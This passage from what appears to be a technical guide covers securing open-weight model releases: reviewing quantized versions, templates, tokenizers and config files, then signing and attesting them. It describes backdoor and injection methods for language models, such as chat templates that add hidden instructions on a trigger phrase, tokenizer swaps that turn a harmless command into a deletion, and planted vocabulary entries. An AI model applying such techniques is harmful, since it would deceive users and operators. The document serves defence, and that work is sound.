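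Automated tests should therefore cover every version. Experts should first review the versions that most people will use and those that will control tools or handle sensitive data. Kadadekar's results suggest that AWQ, GPTQ and 2- or 3-bit formats should come next. Reviewing versions from different schemes is also better than reviewing several neighbouring sizes of one scheme, since planted behaviour may survive one rounding method and disappear under another.

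Kadadekar also proposes a screening score based on changes in how a model words its refusals, such as whether it still opens them with the same phrases. The score flagged all ten dangerous versions for full testing and marked 23 of the 45 versions as low risk. However, Kadadekar set its weights and cutoff using those same versions, and ten cases are too few to rule out a substantial miss rate. The score could help decide which versions to test first, but it would not detect a model that starts recommending a brand or writing insecure code.

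Publishing fewer versions reduces the testing work more reliably than any screening score. Outsiders will still convert an open model themselves, and the developer can't test every conversion. Egashira and colleagues recommended in 2024 that platforms such as Hugging Face test how shared models behave after quantization. A developer can also publish its own tested versions in the most popular formats, so fewer users have to rely on a stranger's conversion.

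## Tokenizers, chat templates and configuration files

Even correctly quantized weights need the small files packaged with them to prepare each message for the model and turn its output back into text. Changing one line in those files can change what the user gets.

### One message from keyboard to answer

Suppose a user types "List the files in this folder" to a version of the example model that can run commands. The message passes through five stages.

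1. The chat template, a small program usually written in a language called Jinja2, adds markers to show that the message came from the user. It also adds any system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The tokenizer splits this text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends.
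3. The model uses those numbers to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. To build the model, the software has already read its dimensions from the configuration, and an index has told it which of the 30 weight files holds each matrix.
4. The software picks a token according to the generation settings, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It continues until it picks a stop token.
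5. The tokenizer looks up the string for each chosen number and joins the strings into text, which in this case is a command for the computer.

An altered vocabulary file can reverse a model's answer when its tokens are converted to text. For example, in a two-word vocabulary where token 1 is "yes" and token 2 is "no", a model that outputs token 2 has answered "no". If someone swaps the two strings in the file, the user reads "yes".

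The generation settings also affect how likely a model is to refuse. The software usually gives a token with score z a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature setting. Suppose the model has only two plausible first tokens, and the one that begins a refusal scores 2 points higher than the one that begins a harmful answer. The harmful answer then has a probability of 1.8% at a temperature of 0.5, 11.9% at 1 and 26.9% at 2.

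Companies divide the review work differently, but a typical arrangement looks like this.

| Part of the release | What a changed line could do | Who usually reviews it | How the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Add hidden instructions or remove markers the model relies on | Engineers who train the model for conversation | Changed lines; different tokens for the same conversation |
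| Token mappings | Give the user or a tool different text from what the model chose | Rarely anyone once training has begun | A different string for the same token number |
| Special and stop tokens | Let typed text pass as a role marker, or end answers too early or too late | Engineers who run the model | Changed token numbers; answers of unusual length |
| Sampling defaults | Make unlikely answers more common | Product engineers | Changed settings; more varied answers |
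| Index of weight files | Load a matrix from an unapproved file | Usually nobody, because a program writes it | An extra file, or one matrix name in two files |
| Custom loading code | Do anything the user's account can do | Software reviewers, if the developer sends it to them | Changed lines; unexpected network or file activity |

The index needs its own check because altering it can change which weights are loaded even when all the original weight files are intact. If an altered index points to an extra 134 MB file for one matrix, software that follows the index will load the matrix from that file, and the digests of the other 30 files will still match.

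### Tampered chat templates

GGUF files contain the chat template and the tokenizer as well as the weights, so anyone who repackages a model can change all three. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates of 18 models from seven families without changing the weights. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the altered template added a hidden instruction to the system prompt. Otherwise it produced the same text as the original template.

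One hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. On 500 factual questions, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the phrase was present. The phrase alone, or the altered template alone, changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Another instruction was to include an attacker's link, which the models did in about 90% of answers when the link was visible and 81% when it was hidden in the formatting.

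The models that follow instructions best tended to be the most vulnerable. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 90.0% to 67.6%. Fogel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that instruction-following is the cause.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for AI agents, the altered template made three models carry out the attacker's task in 19% to 69% of cases with the trigger, compared with at most 0.8% without it. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent test card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. Defences that filter incoming messages did little, because the template adds its instruction after those filters have run. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate on a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the agent could then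 complete no ordinary tasks.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar effects in text classification. An altered template made Llama-3.1-70B give the attacker's chosen label to 99.6% of film reviews containing a trigger word, compared with a normal rate of about 50%. Accuracy on reviews without the trigger was 94.5%, compared with 94.3% before the template was altered. The same attack had no effect on the small Phi-3.5 model, which gave the chosen label to 47% of reviews containing the trigger.

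Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag either team's altered files. The scanners look for malware and unsafe code, and a template that adds a sentence to a prompt contains neither. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to review 40 altered templates five times each. It flagged only five of the templates, and 15 of the 200 reviews reported a problem. A current model may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a reviewer with the approved template could compare the released template with it instead of judging whether an instruction looks malicious.

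*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes how Fogel's employer, the security company Pillar Security, reported the problem to Hugging Face on June 6, 2025, and how the platforms responded. Pillar pointed out that a model's web page displays only the template from the first GGUF file, so a reader could approve a clean template and then download a different one. A week later, Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability, and that it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. According to the 2026 paper, neither company had committed to a fix.

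Two large searches for such templates in published models had different results. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson analysed about 156,000 GGUF models for the software company Splunk, using data from January 2026. After removing duplicates, he inspected about 50 templates and found none that were malicious. *Canary*, a small independent project, scanned 185,000 models and reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty could run code in vulnerable software, and four changed the model's behaviour without running code. One of the four instructed the model to insert a link and not mention the instruction, but the model's name includes "test", so it may have been an experiment.

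The searches may have covered different files. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face in April 2026, far more than the 50 Hodgkinson inspected. Tampered templates seem to be rare, but Hodgkinson's result isn't strong evidence that there were none.

Accidental template mismatches can also weaken safety. Fogel and colleagues cite earlier research, ChatBug, in which models given a different template from the one used in training complied with requests they would normally refuse. They also tested templates written to improve safety, which raised the refusal rate for malicious requests by an average of 12.5% when combined with a safety-oriented system prompt. If a developer evaluates a model with such a template and ships it with another, the published scores may overstate the released model's safety.

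### Changes to the tokenizer

Tokenizer tampering can change a command after the model has generated it. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report from the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed a single string in the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4. In one demonstration, the model generated the token for a command that lists files, but the computer received a command that deletes a file. In others, the altered vocabulary redirected web addresses through another server or added a second action to every tool request.

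These demonstrations show what is possible but don't include success rates. The method works with models in safetensors, ONNX and GGUF, three common formats. Fine-tuning normally keeps the existing vocabulary, so it doesn't remove the change.

A planted vocabulary entry can also stay inactive until someone moves it to another model. Developers sometimes transplant one model's vocabulary into another, calculating weights for the new tokens from the tokens both models share. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes an entry designed to exploit this step. In one example, the receiving model gave a coherent answer about Scottish independence and then added a tag the attacker had chosen.

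Users could imitate the operator by typing text that looks like a special token marking the system's turn. The tokenizer should treat this as ordinary text. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested 16,415 variations of such markers on five models. With no defence, 27.3% of them produced a reserved token. A tokenizer setting meant to prevent this reduced the share to 5.1%, though it was still 18.3% for Qwen3.8-27B. Switching off that setting could therefore make it much easier for users to imitate the operator.

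### Code in model files

Some weight files can run code as soon as a user loads them. Python's pickle format stores a small program that rebuilds the saved objects, and loading the file runs that program, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker can add instructions to that program. Versions 2.6 and later of the machine-learning library PyTorch by default restrict what a pickle file can do, according to Hive Security, but older versions and other libraries may not.

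A safetensors file begins with a list of matrix names, shapes and number formats, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no place for code for the loading software to run.

That protects the computer from code in the weight file but doesn't prevent edits to the weights. A matrix with a rank-one edit has the same name, shape and number format as the original, and the loading software can't check whether its values are the ones the developer approved.

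*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a tool that runs each model and monitors what it does to the computer. Ali and Case used it to check 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms in spring 2026 and found malicious code in 41, all on Hugging Face. One, which gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine, had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times.

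Four existing scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of the 41 malicious models that the new tool found. Those figures could be too high, since they leave out any malicious model that the new tool also missed. The tool looks for harmful actions on the computer, so it can't detect a backdoor that changes only the model's answers.

A package can also carry Python code, which some models need because the standard software doesn't include their design. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found about 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms. Only Hugging Face scanned uploads automatically, while the much smaller OpenMMLab relied on human reviewers. None of the five fully isolated the code when a user loaded a model.

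Users can normally tell the software not to run custom code, but this setting has failed. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models. One extra line in a configuration file could make the library download and run a stranger's code, even with custom code switched off. The flaw lay in how the library read the configuration, so storing the weights in safetensors would not have prevented the attack.

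The flaw affected versions released from August 2025 until Hugging Face fixed it in March 2026. People and automated systems downloaded those versions about 232 million times in that period. Far fewer were at risk, because the flaw also required an optional package with about 1.7 million downloads.

Searching configuration files for suspicious entries produces many false alarms. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used rules that flagged tens of thousands of repositories for containing things like file paths and web addresses. In a sample of 1,000, only two configuration files were malicious. A developer checking its own release can avoid most false alarms by looking only at what has changed since the evaluation.

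### Reviewing the files before release

The review should start with a complete list of the files the evaluators loaded and a list of the files about to ship. Any extra, missing or renamed file needs an explanation. For a GGUF file, the lists should also cover the entries inside it, including the template and vocabulary. If the developer offers 14 quantized versions, the reviewer has to extract the template from each one, because it may be clean in one version and altered in another. The reviewer should also list the matrices in every weight file, confirm that each name appears only once, and check that the index points to the right file.

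Next, the reviewer compares every text file line by line with the evaluated version. Fogel and colleagues recommend this for templates and released a tool for it, but they warn that platforms applying it to every model would flag many harmless changes, because organisations often customise templates. This is less of a problem for a developer checking its own release, because most files should be identical. The templates that Fogel and colleagues altered had fewer than ten added lines, which are easy to miss in a file of several hundred lines but obvious in a comparison.

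Some differences will be legitimate. Hodgkinson found that templates often varied in style or structure because their authors had adapted them to other software. Someone who did not make the change should read each changed line and record why the release needs it.

Testers should check the tokenizer in both directions. NVIDIA notes that strings and token numbers should match one to one, but that common software doesn't enforce this. A round-trip test turns text into numbers and back, then checks that the text is the same. This catches many conversion errors but would miss the swapped "yes" and "no", because the altered tokenizer turns "yes" into 2 and 2 back into "yes". Testers should also compare the numbers with those from the evaluated tokenizer, and look up every number in the vocabulary to confirm that it still gives the same string. A script can look up 128,000 entries in seconds.

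The reviewer then runs a fixed set of conversations through the old and new templates and tokenizers and compares the token IDs position by position. The set should include conversations with and without a system prompt, conversations with several turns, tool requests, and messages that imitate special tokens. Some templates insert today's date, so both runs need to use the same date.

Comparing only the text can miss differences in the tokens, because a special token and a typed imitation can look identical. The 2025 paper *Adversarial Tokenization* also found that splitting the same text into different tokens can weaken a model's safety behaviour while preserving the meaning.

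Matching token sequences don't prove that a template is clean, because the fixed conversations probably won't include an attacker's trigger. The line-by-line comparison would find the added instruction anyway. The conversation test is still useful for finding software errors, such as two programs interpreting the same template differently.

Once the files pass, the developer can hash them together so nobody can later replace one without changing the record. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing weights, configuration and tokenizer files as a unit. Fogel (2026) proposed that CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components, include chat templates as a component that developers can sign. These records don't cover system prompts or serving software, which operators can change after release.

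The developer should also ban custom code that nobody has reviewed. The simplest way is to publish weights in safetensors and use a model design that the standard library already supports. If the model needs its own code, the developer should review that code as it does its other software, and specify the exact version in the release so that the loading program doesn't fetch a newer one. Because the setting that blocks custom code has failed before, testers should first load the finished package on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or access keys.

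## Fingerprinting and signing the release

Once the weights, tokenizer, template and configuration have passed review, the developer needs to be able to tell if anyone changes them. It can do this by listing the files' digests in a signed manifest.

### Digests, manifests and trees

SHA-256, a common function for calculating digests, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The letters "a" and "c" differ by a single bit in the standard computer encoding, but their digests begin ca978112 and 2e7d2c03. Flipping one bit in a 4.7 GB weight file changes its digest just as thoroughly.

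An insider might try to prepare two files with the same digest, submit the harmless one for testing and swap in the other later. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts, or about 11 trillion years for a machine making 10^18 attempts a second. Researchers have found much faster ways for some older hash functions, such as MD5, so a manifest should state which function it uses. in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a standard format for signed statements about software, has a field for this beside each digest.

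Each of the 30 weight files in the example release has a 32-byte digest, for a total of 960 bytes. A manifest lists these digests and those of the smaller files, and hashing the manifest gives a root digest for the whole release. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests using a root digest so that other documents can identify a model by one short number.

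A developer can also arrange digests in a tree. The developer joins the 30 digests in pairs and hashes each pair to get 15, then repeats the process to get 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. When the number is odd, the last digest moves up unpaired. Someone who trusts the final digest needs at most five other digests, instead of all 29, to check that a file belongs to the release. That saves little for 30 files, but it matters for public logs with millions of entries.

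Hashing the 140 GB release takes 70 seconds at 2 GB a second, and hashing all 27 candidates in the earlier selection example would take about 32 minutes. SHA-256 has to process a file from start to finish, so software saves time by hashing several files at once or splitting large files into pieces with separate digests. With 1 GB pieces, each weight file needs five digests and the full set needs 150.

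A digest can show that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the digest, but not that it was the right file at the time. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) makes this point about the digests that software installers check. An attacker who can replace a weight file on a server can often also replace the manifest of digests stored beside it. If the developer has signed the manifest, the attacker also needs a way to sign the replacement.

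### How signing and verification work

A signer has two linked keys. The private key makes signatures and has to stay secret, while the public key checks them and can go to anyone. The RSA signing method shows the principle with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7 and the manifest's digest is 2. The signer raises the digest to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

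2⁷ mod 33 = 29

The signature is 29. A verifier then uses the public key to calculate

29³ mod 33 = 2

This matches the digest, so the signature is valid. If an attacker changes the manifest so that its digest becomes 5, the signature still gives 2, so the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits.

For a model release, the process has five steps.

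1. The developer's program hashes every file and writes the manifest in a fixed order and layout, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
2. It signs the manifest and saves the manifest and signature together in a small file beside the model.
3. The recipient's program checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the key belongs to the expected signer.
4. It hashes the downloaded files itself and compares each digest with the manifest.
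5. It rejects the release if a digest differs, a listed file is missing or an unlisted file is present.

According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software for running models automatically compares digests when it downloads files, but users have to verify the signature themselves.

### Long-lived keys, certificates and Sigstore

The recipient also has to know who owns the public key. In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps one key pair for years and gives the public key to every recipient. The developer can store the private key in a hardware device that signs without releasing the key. An intruder then can't copy the key, but might still be able to send the device a manifest to sign.

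A larger company can run a certificate authority, a service that issues certificates linking keys to named people or systems. Recipients need only the authority's root certificate, so the company can replace individual keys without contacting them. NVIDIA uses certificates for NGC, its model catalogue, and instructs users to download the model, signature and certificate from NGC's servers. Someone who controlled those servers could replace all three, so a recipient should confirm the certificate's digest through another channel and check the certificate against that digest at every later verification.

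Sigstore, an open-source project, lets developers sign a release without storing a private key. The developer or an automated training job logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The signing program creates a new key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to that login. The program signs the manifest, sends a record to a public log and deletes the private key. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021.

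| Arrangement | Main costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived private key | Protecting the key and giving every recipient the right public key | A thief can sign until every recipient stops accepting the key |
| Company certificates | Running a certificate authority and a system for cancelling certificates | Someone who controls the authority can issue a certificate in any name |
| Sigstore | Relying on a login provider and Sigstore's services, and monitoring the log | Someone with a stolen login or control of an automated job can get a valid signature |

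Recipients usually check a Sigstore signature long after its certificate has expired, so they need evidence that the signer used the certificate before it expired. A log entry or an independent timestamp can provide that evidence. The log is append-only and arranges its entries in a tree of digests. In a log with 46 million entries, 26 digests, or 832 bytes, are enough to prove that the log includes a particular entry.

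The log makes a signature visible to anyone who looks, but an insider with access to the release account can still sign. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore goes too far in presenting the log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models that appear to carry the company's signature. If the company checks the log once a day, a false release could circulate for a day before anyone responds. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch for unexpected uses of their identity.

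A public log also reveals when a company signed something. A developer that wants to keep an unreleased model secret can run its own Sigstore services, but outsiders then can't monitor its signatures independently.

Short-lived certificates are meant to limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. In December 2026, *No, not RSA-2048*, from the software security company Chainguard, disclosed a flaw that let someone with a single stolen login token keep making signatures that Sigstore's software accepted, even after the certificate expired. Chainguard had reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Sigstore's model-signing tool depends on one of the libraries they fixed, so anyone verifying models with it should update that library.

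### OpenSSF Model Signing

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard way to sign AI models. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer developed it with the Open Source Security Foundation, and version 1.0 of the software came out on April 4, 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) describes a tool that works with models of any format or size and accepts plain key pairs and certificates as well as Sigstore.

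In the signature file, a statement lists each file's path and digest. An envelope around the statement adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds whatever the recipient needs to check it, such as the certificate. The signature file is separate from the model, so signing doesn't alter the release files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover datasets as well as the model's own files. As of June 2025, the format did not yet support planned fields for details such as training data and hardware.

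NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, initially with a pre-1.0 version of the signing software. IBM signs all checkpoints of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, and its *Granite* page advertises the newer Granite 4.2 as cryptographically signed. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data, that automatically signed models when users uploaded them. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a preview feature in the company's signing product.

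The software is still immature. Version 1.1.1, released in October 2025 and still the latest in May 2026, carries the label "alpha".

Nobody appears to have published a count of OMS signatures on the main model hubs. The closest measurement is of signed commits, an older method in which users sign each change to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) adds that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own "verified" label. These results predate OMS, so they don't show how common signing is now.

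### What a valid signature establishes

If verification succeeds, the recipient has exactly the files that the named key or account signed. Google (2025) describes this as confirming that an application uses "exactly the model that was created by the developers". That is true only if the developers' files reached the signing program unchanged. If someone swaps the checkpoint before signing, the program signs the wrong model and every later verification still succeeds.

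A swap can also succeed after signing. If a developer signs ten candidates with the same key and approves the seventh, someone can replace both the seventh and its signature file with the third and its signature, which is also valid. An old release with a known weakness would pass the same way. The recipient should therefore check that the release's root digest matches the one in the approval record, as well as verifying the signature. For customers to do this, the developer must publish the approved digest somewhere other than the download page.

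A platform's automatic signature may prove even less. In the Kaggle experiment, it showed which account uploaded the files, but not who trained the model. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a software registry signs uploads, a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

A signature on the files also doesn't prove that the signer was honest, that the model is safe or that anyone evaluated it. Proof of evaluation takes a separate signed statement about the tests. A developer can sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor, and attackers have released malicious software with valid signatures. CoSAI says signing doesn't inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It recommends that recipients decide which signers to trust and lower that trust if a signer's claims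 prove false.

### Signed weights and unsigned conversions

A signature on full-precision weights doesn't cover the quantized versions that many people run. Whoever quantizes a model can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest person can sign a tampered version just as easily. To confirm that the quantized files came from the original weights, someone has to repeat the conversion, as described earlier.

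Liu and Tsai checked whether publishers provide enough information for that. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two with no GGUF weight file. For 148 of the other 198, the source weights and any calibration data appeared to be available. But none recorded every input, partly because GGUF has no field for the settings used to build the quantization program. Only 19 specified the llama.cpp release that produced the files.

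Many of these files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate a 4-bit version of IBM's Granite-4.2-3b that someone outside IBM had published. Using only the details on the model's page, they matched 263 of its 363 tensors (the matrices and vectors in the file). The publisher had stored some tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe does. After copying those choices from the published file, Liu and Tsai matched all 363. IBM's signature can't cover that 4-bit version, but a signed list of the conversion's inputs would let others check how the publisher made it.

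Default builds of the quantization program also produced different 4-bit files from the same weights on two processor types. An optimisation that combines a multiplication and an addition into one operation had changed the rounding. Turning it off made the files identical and didn't measurably change the quality of the one model tested.

The developer should also publish the calibration file and list its digest in the signed manifest, because recalculating the data may not reproduce it exactly. When Liu and Tsai recalculated it for another model from the same sample text, the values differed slightly, and using them changed 141 of 335 tensors.

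### Common mistakes

Signing only the weights leaves the other files in the package open to change. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes this as common practice and studies an attack that works through the unsigned files. The attack fails if the developer signs the whole package and the user verifies it when running the model.

Even a signature on the whole folder can leave some files unchecked. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the OMS tool added an option to ignore files that are present but missing from the manifest. This lets a user keep notes in the same folder, but the check would also miss an added template or Python file. The tool can also record which files the signer excluded and skip them during verification, so a reviewer should read that list.

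NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, which guards against changes during distribution but not against changes someone may have made earlier. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. In the example release, the training program would sign the final checkpoint. The merge, quantization and conversion programs would then each verify their inputs and sign their outputs.

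If one person holds the key, an attacker needs to bribe, threaten or deceive only that person. A developer can instead name three signers and have recipients require valid signatures from any two. Losing one key then doesn't block a release. Sigstore took a similar precaution in 2021, when five keyholders signed its root of trust, as Nesbitt recounts. The signers should get the approved digest from the evaluation record, not from the build system that sends the signing request. Otherwise, a compromised build system could give them all the wrong digest.

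Verifiers sometimes mistakenly accept a signature from anyone. Anyone with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, including an attacker, can obtain a valid Sigstore signature in their own name. The OMS tool therefore requires the user to specify the expected account and its login provider. IBM tells Granite users to check for a specific IBM email address.

The verification tool can also be wrong. Version 1.0 of the OMS command-line tool could report success after verification had failed, and return the success code that automated scripts rely on. Version 1.0.1 fixed this. Before relying on any such tool, a developer should check that it rejects three test copies of the release: one with a single bit flipped, one with an unlisted file added and one signed with the wrong account.

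## Tying evaluation results to the signed files

Evaluation reports usually identify a model only by name, whereas a signature covers specific files. A developer can use the same name for many different sets of files, so a favorable report and a valid signature may refer to different sets. The evaluator can address this by signing an attestation that links the test results to the digest of the tested files.

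### A record of one evaluation

in-toto's statement format suits this purpose. A statement has a subject, which identifies the files by digest, a predicate type, which specifies the kind of claim, and a predicate, which contains the claim itself. An evaluation record for the example release might look like this, with invented digests and results.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Manifest of the release candidate, SHA-256 digest 9c41… |
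| Type of claim | Safety evaluation |
| Test suite | Harmful-request tests, version 3.2; digest of the questions and scoring code, 48fa… |
| Settings | 16-bit weights, approved chat template, no system prompt, temperature 0, answers of up to 2,000 tokens |
| Result | Refused 475 of 500 harmful requests |
| Full answers | Digest of the saved transcripts, b6d3… |
| Evaluator | The developer's safety testing team, signing with its own key |
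| Date | November 3, 2026 |

Evaluators should calculate the subject's digest themselves from the files on the test server. If they copy it from an email or a ticket, the record shows only which files they meant to test. The digest of the transcripts lets a later reviewer confirm that nobody has edited the answers.

Under the in-toto rules, software matches a statement to a file purely by digest, and the file's name is optional. Giving an untested file the name of a tested one therefore doesn't make the tested file's statement apply to it. But a statement can list digests of the same file from several hash functions, and a match on any one is enough. The rules leave signers and recipients to agree on acceptable functions, so a developer should accept only strong ones such as SHA-256, not MD5.

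CoSAI calls test scores property claims, which have the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". Whether such a claim is true depends on how A ran the test.

### Linking the records

The evaluator in this example tested the merged 16-bit model, but users will get the 4-bit version. To connect the two, every program that writes new weights should sign a record of its input and output digests.

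| Record | Input | Output or subject | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data and settings | Final checkpoint, 5b1e… | Training program |
| Merge | 5b1e… and the adapter, 77d0… | Release candidate, 9c41… | Merge program |
| Evaluation | Test suite, 48fa… | 9c41… | Evaluator |
| Approval | The evaluation record | 9c41… | Release committee |
| Quantization, conversion and packaging | 9c41… | Shipped files, e07a… | Build system |
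| Evaluation | Test suite, 48fa… | e07a… | Evaluator |

A reviewer can start with the shipped files and work backwards. The build record connects e07a… to 9c41…, which has an evaluation and an approval, and the merge record connects 9c41… to the training run. If someone repeated the merge with last week's adapter and quantized the result, the build record would list a different input, such as 1d36…, and the reviewer would find no evaluation or approval for that input.

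The training and merge records and the evaluation of 9c41… must exist before the committee approves the source checkpoint. Otherwise, someone could write them afterwards to fit whatever the committee approved. The build record and the evaluation of e07a… must exist before publication. The approval can also use a standard format, such as the "verification summary" listed in the documentation for Gradle, a tool for building software. This summary records that a file has been checked against a set of policies. A publishing script can then refuse any release that lacks one.

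A second party still has to repeat the merge and the conversion, because a tampered program can sign records too.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for such records. At the first level, a developer signs each model as a single sealed object. At the second, signatures link a model to the models and other parts it came from, as the training, merge and build records do here. At the third, signed statements also cover how the developer made the model, its properties and its compliance with rules, and software enforces policies automatically. The evaluation and approval records belong to this third level.

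Companies at the third level will often use models from suppliers at the first. CoSAI recommends that these companies' software handle missing records while preserving as much verification as it can. That is reasonable for tracing a model's history, but a missing evaluation of the shipped files should block a release. The levels also describe the records, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could reach the third level with a test suite of ten easy questions.

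### Evaluations inside enclaves

Outsiders who can't see the weights have to trust the evaluator about which files it tested. An enclave can provide hardware evidence instead. It is an isolated part of a computer, with encrypted memory that the computer's administrators can't read or change. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that runs safety tests in enclaves on Amazon's cloud. The prototype uses remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere verify what software an enclave is running.

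1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions. Anyone can inspect and rebuild the enclave's basic software, whose digest is public.
2. The enclave starts up, and a secure chip records digests of the firmware and software it loaded.
3. The enclave creates a new key pair. The chip signs the recorded digests and the new public key with a secret key that nobody can extract from it.
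4. The model's developer checks the chip's signature using the hardware vendor's public key and compares the digests with the expected ones. It then encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
5. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything it received, then runs the tests in a sandbox, which prevents the model or test code from interfering with the rest of the software.
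6. The chip signs a statement that joins the digests of the model, test code and questions to one overall result. The enclave publishes it in a public log.

An outsider learns which test was run, its result, and the digest of the weights tested, without seeing the weights or the questions. If that digest matches the digest in the signed release, the result applies to the released files.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on CPUs because the enclaves couldn't use GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues compared the prototype with three setups outside an enclave, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

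| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave run was only about 10% slower than a run without one, though it needed a more expensive machine. Most of the slowdown came from not using a GPU. By the prices in the table, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the four-core run without an enclave. A test suite whose answers total 5 million tokens would take 31 days in the enclave and about seven hours on the GPU.

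Newer hardware removes most of this slowdown. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a 15.4% loss of speed for enclaves on NVIDIA's H100 GPU when the GPU handles one request at a time, and 2.9% when it handles 64. Evaluators can send many prompts at once, so their loss would be closer to 2.9%, which would add about 12 minutes to the seven-hour test.

Memory is a harder limit. An H100 has 80 GB, enough for the example release's 40 GB version but not for the 140 GB source checkpoint. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues reported that enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs. They suggest quantizing a large model inside an enclave, testing the quantized version and deploying the full one, with an attestation to prove that the quantized version came from the full model. This is a weak substitute for testing the full model, since even quantization without tampering can change how safely a model behaves.

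Enclaves also require trust in the hardware vendor. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, such as timing, and have broken their protections in other ways. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a critical review of published figures, notes that NVIDIA's H100 protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This gap matters more for evaluations than for ordinary cloud computing, because the developer has a reason to want a good result and may own the machine. A third party should therefore host the enclave. The parties could also repeat the test on hardware from several vendors, so that outsiders can rely on whichever they trust, but each extra vendor increases the risk of a leak, since one broken enclave is enough to expose the weights.

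The same hardware can link a test to the model that users later receive. In the last stage of Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave that serves users loads a model only if its digest matches the one from the audit, and attaches an attestation to each reply. Anthropic and the security company Irregular have published design principles for serving models in enclaves, mainly to protect the weights and users' data.

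### Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a hidden model produced a given output, without relying on a chip vendor. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer then turns the model's calculation into a long list of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

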